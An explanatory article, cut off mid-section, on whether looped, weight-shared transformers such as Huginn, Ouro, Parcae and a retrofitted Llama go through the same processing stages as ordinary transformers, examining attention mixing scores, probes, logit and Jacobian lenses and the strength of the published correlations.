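# Processing stages in looped and weight-shared transformers

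## What looped transformers are, and what a processing stage is

A looped transformer is a neural network that sends its input through one block of layers several times, using the same weights on every pass. An ordinary transformer, the design behind today's large language models, runs each layer once, and each layer has its own weights. Researchers have found that the early, middle and late layers of ordinary transformers tend to do different work. It is not obvious what happens to this pattern in a model that has eight layers and runs four of them thirty-two times.

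### Layers and the residual stream

A transformer language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers), which every layer reads and adds to. Together, these running vectors are called the *residual stream*.

Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information between tokens: for every token, it spreads a fixed budget of weight over that token and the ones before it, and brings in a mixture of their contents in those proportions. A layer runs several such operations, called heads, side by side. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of artificial neurons, then works on each token's vector separately. Leaving out the normalisation steps that keep the numbers in range, a layer turns the stream X into X′ like this:

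X̂ = X + Attention(X)

X′ = X̂ + MLP(X̂)

Both parts add to the stream rather than overwriting it, so an early layer's output stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. For the same reason, an experimenter can remove a layer and the rest of the model still receives a stream it can more or less use. After the last layer, an output step called the unembedding converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

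### What looping changes

A looped language model has up to three parts. The *prelude* is a few layers that run once at the start. The *recurrent block* is a sequence of layers that the model runs repeatedly, and one complete pass through it is a *loop*. The *coda* runs once at the end and prepares the output. The prelude and coda each have their own weights. Some models have only the recurrent block.

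Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, write a loop as a composition of functions. If the block has k layers, B₁ to Bₖ, one loop computes

S(X) = Bₖ(… B₂(B₁(X)) …)

and the model applies S to its own output once per loop. They call each single execution of a layer a *virtual layer*, so two layers looped eight times give sixteen virtual layers. The total number of virtual layers, prelude and coda included, is the model's *effective depth*.

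Many designs also feed the embedded prompt back into the block at every loop, which is called *input injection*. For each token, the model joins the state from the previous loop end to end with the output of the prelude. A learned matrix then reduces the result to normal size before the block's first layer runs. Injection makes the state more likely to converge over repeated loops. It also means the starting state doesn't need to contain the prompt, and several models start from random numbers. Without injection, the prompt enters only once, as the starting state, and the residual stream has to preserve it through every later loop.

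### From the Universal Transformer to current models

The idea is older than today's language models. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) traces one strand of it to 2016, when Alex Graves proposed a way for recurrent neural networks to learn how much computation to spend on each input. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues applied this to the transformer in *Universal Transformers* (2018). Their model repeats one shared step, attention followed by a small transition function, which updates the vectors of all tokens in parallel. At each step, the model adds a fixed pattern of sine waves to every vector, encoding the token's position and the step number. This step signal lets the shared weights respond differently at different steps. The model also produces a halting probability for each token at each step. Once a token's running total is high enough, its vector stops changing while the others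 continue to be updated.

On bAbI, a set of twenty question-answering tasks about short stories, a standard transformer trained on all the tasks together (in the larger, 10,000-example setting) averaged 22.1% error, while the looped model with halting averaged 0.29%. The looped model also took more steps on questions that needed more facts, averaging 2.3 steps for one supporting fact, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three. But halting slightly hurt machine translation, and *Universal Transformers Need Memory* describes a broader trend of designers leaving halting out.

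A year later, *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) took repetition to its limit. Networks that reuse one set of weights and receive the input again at every layer often approach a *fixed point*, a state that another pass leaves unchanged. As *On the Theory of Implicit Deep Learning* (2021) explains, a deep equilibrium model uses a root-finding method to compute the fixed point directly, which is equivalent to running infinitely many layers. The model is designed so that its output depends on the fixed point and not on the steps taken to reach it, so those steps need not form a sequence of processing stages.

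Large looped language models arrived in 2025, with the aim of improving reasoning. A conventional reasoning model does extra computation by writing more text before it answers. Huginn, the model introduced by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, runs extra loops instead. It has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. Its scores on reasoning benchmarks rose with more loops, up to a computational load equivalent to that of a 50-billion-parameter model. Looping saves only parameters. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop requires a full pass through the block, so waiting time multiplies, and that standard implementations store attention data separately for every layer in every loop, so memory use grows too. Blayney and colleagues also worry that reasoning that stays in the residual stream leaves no text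 for people to read or control, which is one reason to study what the loops are doing.

Four designs recur in the research on stages. The dimensions below come from Blayney and colleagues, and the effective depths are calculated from them.

| Model | Layers in prelude, block, coda | Loops in training | Starting state | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | token embeddings, no injection | 96 |
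| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | random, with injection | 132 |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | random, with injection | 200 |
| Parcae (three sizes) | 2, 2, 2; 4, 4, 4; or 6, 6, 6 | 8 | random, with injection | 20, 40 or 60 |

For Ouro the sum is 24 × 4 = 96. For Huginn it is 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132, based on the unrolled layout in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), and for retrofitted Llama it is 4 + (6 × 32) + 4 = 200. Where training draws the number of loops at random, as it does for Huginn and Parcae, the table gives the target mean.

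These models differ in ways that matter for processing stages. Ouro's recurrent block is an entire 24-layer network, so it has room for all the processing that an unlooped model of that size does. Huginn's recurrent block has only four layers. Retrofitted Llama began as a pretrained unlooped model, Llama 3.2 1B, which was cut up and trained further with a loop in the middle. It has 14 distinct layers, compared with 16 in the original, and any stages it shows may be left over from the original model.

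The training procedure could matter too. *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Hierarchical Visual Cues Injection* (2026) describes how Huginn's trainers drew the number of loops from a heavy-tailed distribution at each training step and backpropagated gradients through only the last eight loops. A block trained this way usually has no information about how many loops remain, so it is unlikely to learn to do a particular job only at a fixed loop, such as loop 20.

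### Stages in models that run each layer once

A *stage* here is a stretch of consecutive virtual layers that does a recognisably different kind of work from the layers before and after it. The phrase "stages of inference" comes from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024). They took eight models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families and, for each layer in turn, either deleted it, so that the residual stream bypassed it, or swapped it with its neighbour. Without retraining, the models kept between 72% and 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token.

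Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly withstood it. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm, and swapping two neighbours did less than deleting one. Layers that can be swapped probably do similar jobs, or at least jobs that don't depend on each other's results. Consistent with this, Lad and colleagues compared the outputs of all pairs of layers and found blocks of adjacent layers with similar representations.

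They proposed four stages based on these results and other measurements, made on sixteen models from five families with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The first stage is *detokenization*. Tokens are often fragments, and the early layers assemble them into words and names. Attention in these layers concentrates on nearby tokens, and some heads specialise in joining the pieces of a word, such as one in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located English detokenization in Llama2-7B at layer 1, where attention passes a signal forward from a word's earlier fragments and the MLP combines that signal with the last fragment's embedding.

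In *feature engineering*, the model builds up information about meaning but does not yet use much of it to predict the next token. The evidence comes from comparing two methods. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a hidden state. Probes for which sense of a word is meant, such as a river bank or a financial bank, do best on the middle layers. The *logit lens* applies the model's own output step to an intermediate state, as though the model had stopped there. Through the early and middle layers, the resulting next-token predictions are still very uncertain.

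*Prediction ensembling* begins around the midpoint. The logit-lens prediction narrows and moves towards the final prediction, while the MLPs contain growing numbers of "prediction neurons", whose output weights raise the probability of particular tokens. The density of these neurons peaks roughly 85% of the way through. Lad and colleagues call this "ensembling" because the neurons seem to work in groups. In GPT-2 XL, a probe reading many of them together predicted whether the next token would end in "-ing" better than a probe reading any single neuron.

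The last few layers do *residual sharpening*. Suppression neurons, which make tokens less likely, now outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLPs make larger changes to the residual stream. To test this stage, Lad and colleagues applied a crude form of looping to models that hadn't been trained for it, running each of five consecutive layers twice (5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and so on). Repeating layers from the second half of the model made the final prediction more confident, and repeating those at 80–90% of depth also improved benchmark scores.

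The evidence is stronger for some of these four stages than for others. Deletion and swapping show directly that the layers at the ends of the stack differ from those in the middle, but they barely distinguish one middle layer from another. The evidence for separating feature engineering from prediction ensembling therefore comes from probes, neuron counts and the logit lens. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Lad and colleagues write that stage boundaries "are approximate", that several stages may occur within one layer, and that individual tokens may follow paths the averages hide. In the abstract of the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), they present the four stages as a hypothesis.

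*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) divides the same stack into three stages and ties their boundaries to changes in the size of token vectors in the residual stream. During *mixing*, roughly the first fifth of the layers, attention spreads broadly and moves information between tokens. Then a few dimensions of one token's vector, usually the marker that opens the text, become extremely large. These *massive activations* start the second stage, *compression*, which lasts until about 85% of depth. Many heads now focus their attention on the oversized token, which carries almost no information, so mixing largely stops. In the final stage, *refinement*, the other tokens' vectors grow to a size comparable to that token's, and attention shifts to sharp, local patterns that adjust individual predictions.

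Geometry partly explains the link between massive activations and compression. Let M be the squared length of the oversized vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a bound implying that a single direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. If M is a thousand times R, that is at least 99.9%, so the stream as a whole has almost collapsed onto one line.

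They also tested the causal claim by removing only what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The massive activation did not form, the share of heads using that token as an attention sink dropped from between 0.85 and 1.0 to zero, and the compression did not happen. This is stronger evidence than most of what supports the four-stage scheme, but it establishes only what causes the middle stage's attention pattern and geometry, not what the middle layers compute.

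In Pythia 410M, the shift into compression comes at layer 5 whatever the prompt. In the two Pythia models tracked through training, it appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, so the pattern is learned, but very early in training. The architecture may also affect it. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports the same three phases in a baseline transformer and suggests that gated attention, a variant that filters information at every layer, may reduce or remove the need for a sharp middle phase.

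The two schemes are mostly alike at the beginning but differ after that. Prediction ensembling starts near the midpoint, well inside the stage Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call compression. They saw the same shift, with scores on text prediction and multiple-choice questions beginning to improve in the later part of that stage, but they did not count it as a separate stage because no change in massive activations marks it. The number of stages in a transformer therefore depends partly on which marker is used. Blayney and colleagues adopt the three-stage scheme for looped models, but they call the middle stage *embedding* and identify it by how well a linear probe can read answers from the stream, because the looped models they studied do not consistently show compression.

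### Within loops and across loops

The virtual layers of a recurrent block form a grid, with one row per loop and one column per layer. In retrofitted Llama, the grid has 32 rows and six columns. A model has *within-loop stages* if the layers along a row do different work from one another and the pattern returns in each loop. It has *across-loop stages* if the work of a single layer changes down its column, from loop to loop. A model could have both kinds of stages, or neither.

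Stages within a block and stages across loops need different explanations. Layers in a block can do different work because they have different weights, as in an unlooped model. From one loop to the next, the weights and the injected prompt stay the same, and only the incoming state differs, including any step signal like the one in the Universal Transformer. A block with a single layer can therefore have only across-loop stages. The Universal Transformer repeats a single shared step, and Dehghani and colleagues saw its work change across steps. On bAbI, attention started nearly uniform and in later steps focused on the facts needed for the answer.

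*Deep Equilibrium Models* notes that a network with shared weights can reproduce any deep network of the same depth if its layers are wider, with the width growing only linearly. Weight sharing therefore allows a full sequence of stages across loops, but whether training ever produces one is an empirical question. Once the state reaches a fixed point, every later loop repeats the same computation, so there is no further change across loops. There can still be different stages within each loop. Blayney and colleagues prove that when a whole block reaches a fixed point, each layer in it does too, and these fixed points can differ from layer to layer. The stream may therefore repeat the same cycle indefinitely, with each layer performing a different step.

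Researchers have three partly overlapping views of what looped language models do in practice. Blayney and colleagues hold that each loop goes through early, middle and late stages, much as a whole unlooped model does, and that the next loop repeats them. A second view is that the same weights do different work in early and late loops because the state they receive has changed. A third is that the model reaches its answer within the first few loops and mostly refines it in the later ones.

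## How stages are measured when layers repeat

All three views rely on measurements of individual virtual layers, and how researchers arrange those measurements affects which stages they can see. If a block of six layers runs for eight loops, measuring each virtual layer once gives 48 numbers. Blayney and colleagues plot such numbers in two ways. The first groups them by loop, which gives eight curves, one for each pass through the block. These curves are plotted against relative depth within the pass, with the prelude and coda at the two ends. The second groups the numbers by layer, which gives six curves plotted against the loop number.

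Within-loop stages appear in the first plot as eight closely spaced curves that rise and fall, and in the second as flat lines at different heights. Across-loop stages separate the curves in the first plot and make the lines slope in the second. Averaging over loops before plotting therefore hides across-loop stages, and measuring only at the end of each loop hides within-loop stages.

Blayney and colleagues compare a looped model with an unlooped one by correlating the two models' profiles, interpolating where the numbers of layers differ. The correlation measures only how similar the profiles' shapes are. It would not change if every layer's score rose by the same amount from one loop to the next, so scores can drift somewhat between loops even if the correlation is high in every loop.

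### Attention patterns and the shape of the stream

The *mixing score* measures how evenly a head spreads its attention. For a text of T tokens, Blayney and colleagues define it as

Mixing score = 1/(T − 1) × Σ H(Aᵢ)/log i, summed from i = 2 to T

Here Aᵢ is the row of attention weights that token i gives to itself and the tokens before it, and H(Aᵢ) is the row's entropy, −Σ α log α over its weights α. Token i has only i tokens to attend to, so its entropy can't exceed log i. Dividing by log i puts every row on a scale from 0 (all attention on one token) to 1 (attention spread evenly).

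If the fourth token of a text has attention weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), their entropy is 0.250 + 3 × 0.230 = 0.940. Dividing by log 4 = 1.386 gives the row a score of about 0.68. If the weights are (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the entropy is 0.168 and the score is about 0.12.

The original score, from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, was a plain average of row entropies. In that version, early tokens lower the score because they have few others to attend to, even after division by log T. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a four-token text would score 0.57. The revised score leaves out the first token, which can attend only to itself and so always has zero entropy.

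The mixing score doesn't depend on which tokens receive the attention, so moving the 0.7 to a different token doesn't change it. Two other measures partly capture where attention goes. *Sink rate* is the share of a layer's heads that place at least 0.3 of their attention on the first token, averaged over the text. *Column-sum concentration* adds up the attention each token receives and measures how unequal the totals are, from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one token receives all the attention). The values below are calculated from the definitions for a single head and a text of 100 tokens.

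| Attention pattern | Mixing score | Average attention on first token | Column-sum concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all available tokens | 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| All on the first token | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All on the second token, once available | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Each token on itself | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The mixing score can't separate the last three patterns, although their effects differ. A head whose tokens attend to themselves still transforms each token's content, while one that attends to an uninformative first token adds almost nothing. Sink rate misses the third of these patterns, which is a practical problem because OLMo-2, one of the models Blayney and colleagues studied, often concentrates its attention on punctuation. Concentration detects sinks anywhere in the text but barely distinguishes self-attention from even mixing. All three measures are usually averages over a layer's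 heads, so a middling score may come from two groups of heads that behave in opposite ways.

*Residual entropy* measures how evenly the total squared length of the token vectors in the residual stream is spread across perpendicular directions. Low entropy marks the compression stage, but a single massive activation is enough to produce it, regardless of the other tokens' vectors.

### Probes, the logit lens and neuron counts

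To test for the embedding stage, Blayney and colleagues train linear probes on multiple-choice science questions. Unlike the previous measures, the probes test what information a layer holds. The researchers pair each question with each candidate answer, run every pair through the frozen model, and average the token vectors at each virtual layer. A separate probe for each virtual layer scores these averages, and the highest-scoring candidate is the probe's answer. The probes' accuracy on new questions shows where in the block right answers are easiest to tell from wrong ones.

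Their test for refinement is the logit lens, which needs no training. They choose the candidate answer whose tokens the lens gives the highest probability. Unlike the lens, a probe can adapt to each layer, so a layer may do well on the probe test and badly on the lens test. In that case the information is present, but not in a form the output step can use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, calls this dependence on format a critical limitation of the logit lens.

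Probes have the opposite weakness, because they can detect information that the model may not use, such as leftovers from an earlier loop. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained small looped models to follow a chain of links from node to node, and then trained probes to identify each node along the way. They subtracted the accuracy of control probes trained on shuffled labels, to remove any accuracy that came from fitting noise. Even with this correction, the probes could still identify nodes for about two loops after the model had passed them. In the run where they compared the probes with the model's own output step, the output step never gave passed nodes more than 10% of the probability.

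Counts of prediction and suppression neurons don't help find across-loop stages, because these neurons are identified from weights alone, and the weights are the same in every loop. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) identifies them by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, which gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. A prediction or suppression neuron strongly raises or lowers, respectively, the scores of a small group of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and barely affects the rest.

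This calculation doesn't use a prompt, so a looped layer has the same counts in loop 1 and loop 30. The counts can still show differences between the layers of a block, but they don't measure how strongly each neuron fires, which may change from loop to loop.

### How readings of Huginn and Ouro went wrong

The choice of lens can reverse a result. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu and colleagues gave Huginn short arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to answer without writing out steps. They read the state after each of the block's four layers, over 16 loops, with both the logit lens and what they call the coda lens, which first passes the state through Huginn's two coda layers.

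For one problem, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships" after the fourth layer of the last loop, while the coda lens gave the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words like "answer" and "clarification". With either lens, a plot across all virtual layers swings sharply up and down in every loop. Anyone using only one lens could mistake these swings for processing stages.

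Lu and colleagues then looked for a step-by-step chain of reasoning, using the best layer for each lens. They took 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly and that had a single-digit intermediate result, such as the 6 in 2 × 3 + 1. If the model worked in steps, 6 should have become likely before 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer generally ahead. In most examples their order briefly reversed around loop 6, and Lu and colleagues did not explain why.

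Lu and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of a latent chain, though they don't rule one out. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that the method may be partly responsible, because Lu and colleagues trained no probes. In Sesodia and colleagues' own models, probes found every intermediate node in most training runs on four-step chains, while the logit lens followed the whole chain in only one run for each loop count tested. But Lu and colleagues also measured accuracy, which doesn't depend on any lens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huginn without written reasoning scored 3.1% with four loops and 4.9% with 32, and more loops didn't help. With written reasoning it scored 24.9%.

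A more elaborate lens has different problems. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, adapted a method from unlooped models that translates a layer's state into the format of a later target layer before unembedding it. The translation is a matrix,

J = E[∂h_target/∂h_layer]

which gives the average effect of a small change in the layer's state on the target's state. They estimated it from 1,000 prompts.

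The first version of Wang and Reid's lens for Ouro 2.6B, which loops 48 layers four times, used the model's final state as the target. This lens returned punctuation throughout the first three loops. When they fitted separate lenses for the end of each loop, meaningful content appeared from loop 2 onwards.

They traced the failure with a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The word "Italy" never appears in the prompt, but they confirmed that both loop 2 and loop 3 represented it. Translation within one loop preserved "Italy", as did translation across 39 layers of an unlooped model, Qwen3.6-27B, but translation from loop 2 to loop 3 lost it.

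Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which scores a prediction at the end of every loop. Each loop therefore puts its results into a form close to output tokens, and the next loop converts them back in a way that an averaged linear map can't capture. Ouro has no input injection, so the state at the end of loop 2 must still contain all the information loop 3 uses, even though the translation fails.

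In Huginn, which has no such scoring step between loops, the lens works over a distance of about two loops. This created another false pattern when only four targets were used, spaced several loops apart. Readable content seemed to build up as the loops went on, but the rise came from the uneven distance between each layer and its target. With a target at the end of every loop, the amount of readable content was roughly level through the middle of the run. The lens also misses content the model is holding but not currently using, because it detects content only through that content's effect on the target.

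### Reading at the end of a loop

Some of these difficulties disappear at the end of a loop, because every loop ends at the same point in the network. The layers that normally follow the last loop can therefore take the state from the end of an earlier loop directly as input. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues say in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) that reading the state this way "needs no approximation". *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) uses this method on a model with four loops. It decodes from a copy of the output layers' stored data so that the readings don't affect the text the model generates.

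*Right Direction, Wrong Step* (2026) notes that Ouro's loop-end state goes straight to the output head, while Huginn's goes through the coda first. This partly explains what Lu and colleagues saw, because after Huginn's fourth layer the coda lens follows the model's normal route to an answer, while the logit lens skips the coda's two layers. It doesn't explain why the logit lens gave sensible digits after the first three layers. Wang and Reid even found that, on chat prompts, the probability the logit lens gave the correct next token was highest after the fourth layer, though it was low throughout the block. The two studies may disagree because they used different prompts.

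A state taken from the right place in a loop may still decode poorly if the output layers haven't learned to read states from that loop. Ouro's training covers the end of every loop, and Huginn trains with random loop counts, so its coda receives states from many different loops. The models in *Inside the Loop* were trained only on their output after a fixed final loop, which may be why the logit lens rarely tracked their intermediate steps.

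Training on loop ends also affects how measurements change within a loop. In Ouro, Wang and Reid found that the logit lens matched the model's actual next token at 64–71% of positions at loop ends, but at only 1–7% in the middle of a loop. This training directly rewards a rise in logit-lens accuracy towards the end of each loop, so the rise is weak evidence that the model would organise itself that way without such training.

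Readings taken at the end of each loop can also miss differences between states. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that when the output step includes normalisation, the length of the state vector has little effect on the predictions. The length may still affect the next loop, because in many designs each layer adds its output to the unnormalised state, and the same addition has less effect on a longer vector. So two states can give identical predictions but develop differently in later loops.

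### From readable to used

Attention scores, residual entropy and neuron counts describe a layer, while probes and lenses show what can be read from its output. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the state and check whether the answer changes. One method is activation patching, which copies a state from a run on another prompt into the current run, then runs the remaining loops. Sesodia and colleagues used it to confirm that their models relied on the states the probes had read.

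Interventions can also correct conclusions drawn from readings. Huginn recomputed its answers from the prompt in every loop, but readings alone made it look as if the model had stored them. Through the Jacobian lens, its answer to a question about the capital of "the country famous for sushi" was readable from loop 2 or 3 to loop 16. When Wang and Reid removed the injected prompt from loop 8 onwards in a set of similar tests, the answer's median rank among all possible tokens, which had held at 11 through loop 7, fell to 2,749 in loop 8 and soon afterwards to chance level.

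Later loops can also hide the effect of an intervention. When Wang and Reid removed the direction for a key concept from loop 2 of Ouro, all 42 answers that had been correct stayed correct. When they removed ten directions from the same loop, only six stayed correct. Later loops had probably rebuilt the missing concept in the first test, so that result alone doesn't show that loop 2 was unimportant.

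## The view that every loop repeats the early, middle and late stages

Blayney and colleagues write that "each loop mirrors the behavior of the entire depth of comparable feedforward models", a feedforward model being one without loops. If so, each of Ouro's four loops mixes information between tokens, builds a representation of what the text means and then sharpens a prediction, rather than doing a quarter of one long computation.

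The view makes two claims. The first, specialisation, is that every layer in the block keeps its own job from loop to loop. The second, resemblance, is that these jobs come in the same order as in an ordinary transformer. Layers could be specialised without following that order, and the evidence for specialisation is much stronger than the evidence for resemblance.

If each loop goes through stages similar to those of an unlooped model, designers could reuse what researchers already know about unlooped models. Blayney and colleagues suggest, for example, that predictable stages would allow sparser attention in some layers and smaller MLPs in the middle ones.

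### Four models and their unlooped counterparts

Blayney and colleagues ran Ouro 1.4B, Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae 770M on 256 questions drawn at random from the GSM8K test set, measured every virtual layer, and averaged the results over the questions.

They repeated the measurements on 256 examples from HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, because mathematics problems might bring out unusual behaviour. The profiles barely changed. Heads tended to put more attention on the first token, and a retrofitted version of OLMo-2 concentrated its attention slightly more, but the order of the stages stayed the same. The science questions for the probes and the logit lens came from ARC-Easy.

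The unlooped models in the comparison isolate the effect of looping to different degrees. Parcae has the cleanest control, a model with the same design and number of parameters, trained to run its block only once. Retrofitted Llama's control is Llama 3.2 1B, the model it was converted from. Ouro has no closely matched unlooped model. Blayney and colleagues compare it with Llama, which differs from it in training data and design as well as in looping, so a poor match could have several causes.

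### Layers keep their jobs from loop to loop

The most direct evidence for specialisation comes from looped models alone. Blayney and colleagues ran each model for eight loops and compared the attention weights of every pair of virtual layers. For each pair, they took the square root of the summed squared differences between the weights, so a small number means similar attention.

Maps of how similar attention is between virtual layers have diagonal stripes spaced one block apart, because a layer's attention is closest to its own attention in other loops. If attention changed steadily with depth, each virtual layer would most resemble its immediate neighbours. In retrofitted Llama, whose block has six layers, the third layer of loop 5 resembles the third layer of loop 2, eighteen virtual layers earlier, more than it resembles the layer just before it.

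Mixing scores repeat in the same way. In retrofitted Llama, each layer's score changes during the first few loops and then hardly changes, so the scores rise and fall in the same pattern every six virtual layers. Ouro also shows this repetition, at least over eight loops, although its state keeps drifting while the states of the other three models settle at fixed points. The pattern is weakest in Huginn, where the outputs of all four looped layers become similar to one another, but it is still partly visible.

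Repetition alone is not very informative, though, because the same weights, given nearly the same input, will produce nearly the same attention. Blayney and colleagues prove a bound to this effect, and their illustration of layers settling into a repeating cycle comes from an untrained model with random weights. A loop can therefore repeat a cycle of distinct steps without any of those steps being useful. To show that the cycle consists of real processing stages, Blayney and colleagues need to compare it with trained unlooped models and test what the layers contribute to an answer.

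### How closely the profiles match

To compare looped models with unlooped ones, Blayney and colleagues build a mixing profile for each loop from the scores of the prelude, the block during that loop, and the coda, in that order. They correlate this profile with the unlooped model's. A correlation of 1 means the two profiles have exactly the same shape, 0 means they have no linear relation, and a negative value means one tends to rise where the other falls.

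| Model | Correlation with unlooped profile | Layers in the profile | Layers that loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | 0.89 | 14 | 6 |
| Parcae 770M | 0.81 | 18 | 6 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0.47 | 24 | 24 |
| Huginn | −0.24 | 8 | 4 |

Retrofitted Llama matches its original model most closely, and retrofitted versions of OLMo-2 and TinyLlama also follow theirs. But these models don't fit the view that each loop repeats every stage of an unlooped model. Blayney and colleagues report that the prelude handles the early stage, the recurrent block cycles through the middle stages, and the coda handles the late stage. The early and late stages therefore happen only once.

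This division makes sense given how the prompt enters the loop. Olszowiec and colleagues call loops with input injection, such as Huginn's and Parcae's, "re-read" loops, and loops without it, such as Ouro's, "carry" loops. Retrofitted Llama's is also a re-read loop. In a re-read model, the prelude processes the prompt before the block receives it, so there is little need for the block to repeat the early work.

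Parcae's result is the best evidence that looping preserves a model's stages, because its control differs only in running the block once. However, neither Parcae nor its control follows the sequence of stages found in older language models. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to features Parcae borrows from Nanochat, a small open-source language model. One such feature is value embeddings, which feed extra information about each token directly into attention. Parcae therefore supports the claim that a looped model resembles its unlooped counterpart, but not that every loop goes through mixing, embedding and refinement.

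Huginn is a counterexample. Blayney and colleagues found no unlooped model with a mixing profile like Huginn's, and in an earlier version of their paper they called Huginn a negative result in which the stages "do not occur". They attribute this to its repeated normalisation of the residual stream, which prevents massive activations from forming.

Ouro is the only one of the four models whose block is an entire network, so it is the only one in which a loop could repeat every stage. Blayney and colleagues write that its mixing profile "closely mirrors the Llama family", which they find striking because Ouro was trained with loops from the start. The correlation of 0.47 is more modest than that wording implies. A linear relation with one profile accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other (0.47 squared), compared with 79% for retrofitted Llama.

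Ouro's match is better in the first loop, where the correlation is 0.64 and the share is 41%. A plausible reason is that in loop 1, Ouro's first layer receives token embeddings, as Llama's does. In every later loop, it receives the output of Ouro's last layer, which never happens in an unlooped model.

### What the prelude and coda add to the match

The two highest correlations come from profiles made up mostly of layers that never loop. In retrofitted Llama, 8 of the 14 layers run once, and in Parcae 12 of the 18 do. The prelude's scores are the same in every profile because it runs only once, before the first loop. Blayney and colleagues also attach the same coda scores, measured after loop 32, to all eight loops they plot, so the profile for loop 1 ends with a late stage that never received loop 1's output. Because most of each profile is shared, high correlations in all eight loops are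 not eight separate confirmations.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that retrofitted Llama's eight run-once layers match the unlooped model perfectly. Suppose also that, in both models, the run-once layers and the looped layers have the same average score, but that the variance of the scores is v times as large among the run-once layers. The overall correlation r then depends on the correlation over the six looped layers alone, r_loop, as follows:

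r = (8v + 6 × r_loop) / (8v + 6)

If v is 1, an overall correlation of 0.89 requires r_loop to be about 0.74, which would be a good match, but if v is 6, r_loop could be almost zero. For Parcae, which has twelve layers that run once and six that loop, an overall correlation of 0.81 requires r_loop to be 0.43 when v is 1, and zero when v is about 2.1.

Nobody has published these variances, but values of v well above 1 are possible. Mixing often peaks in the early layers of unlooped models, which would make a prelude's scores stand out. But Llama models can also mix strongly in their middle layers, so the looped layers in retrofitted Llama may well contribute part of the shape.

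A correlation over the looped layers alone would remove the doubt, and it could also distinguish between two versions of the view. Researchers could compare the block with the middle section of the unlooped model and with the whole unlooped model, scaled to the same length. A better match with the middle section would mean that each loop repeats only the middle stages, while a better match with the whole model would mean that even a six-layer block goes through all the stages in compressed form.

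Blayney and colleagues report no such correlation in the main text or the appendix. It would be easy to add, because they have released their code and estimate that all their stage measurements take less than half a day on a single A10 graphics card. But the result for any one model would be noisy. With only six points, two unrelated profiles would have a correlation of at least 0.81, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar scores, which makes chance matches even more common. A convincing test would have to combine several models.

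This problem doesn't affect Ouro, which has no prelude or coda. Its 0.47 is therefore the only correlation in the study that already covers looped layers alone. With 24 points, the corresponding one-in-twenty threshold is about 0.40, so Ouro's resemblance to Llama is probably real, though moderate.

### Where answers and predictions appear in the loop

Mixing scores describe only how a layer spreads its attention, so the tests on ARC-Easy are stronger evidence for the claim that the stages are functional. Linear probes, the test for the embedding stage, did best around the middle of the block. The logit lens, the test for refinement, did better towards the end.

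An unlooped model has this order too, with meaning easiest to read in the middle and predictions near the end. If looped models stretched that sequence across the whole run, the probe peak would fall in the middle loops, and the logit lens would work well only in the last few. Both patterns appear inside the block, which is good evidence that much of the sequence takes place within a loop. As with the mixing profiles, the horizontal axis of these plots includes the prelude and coda in models that have them, so only the part of the curve inside the block shows what a loop repeats.

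Measurements of prediction uncertainty also support this view. Entropy-Lens tracks how uncertain the logit-lens prediction is at each layer, and in unlooped models this uncertainty falls from around the midpoint onwards. If the loops formed one long sequence of stages, uncertainty should fall from each loop to the next, but Blayney and colleagues found no meaningful fall. This counts against one kind of across-loop stage, in which the model gradually narrows its prediction. The content of the prediction could still change across loops, since a model can switch answers without becoming more confident.

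The weights also offer some support for this view. Looped models tend to have prediction and suppression neurons at similar relative depths to unlooped models. In Ouro, this comparison covers only looped layers. If the late part of Ouro's block has the weights for shaping a prediction, those weights are available in both loop 1 and loop 4, though the neurons may not fire equally strongly in both.

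### Ouro's return from next-token form

In loops after the first, Ouro's logit-lens accuracy follows a U shape that an unlooped model would not need. It starts high, falls through the early layers, and climbs again towards the end of the block.

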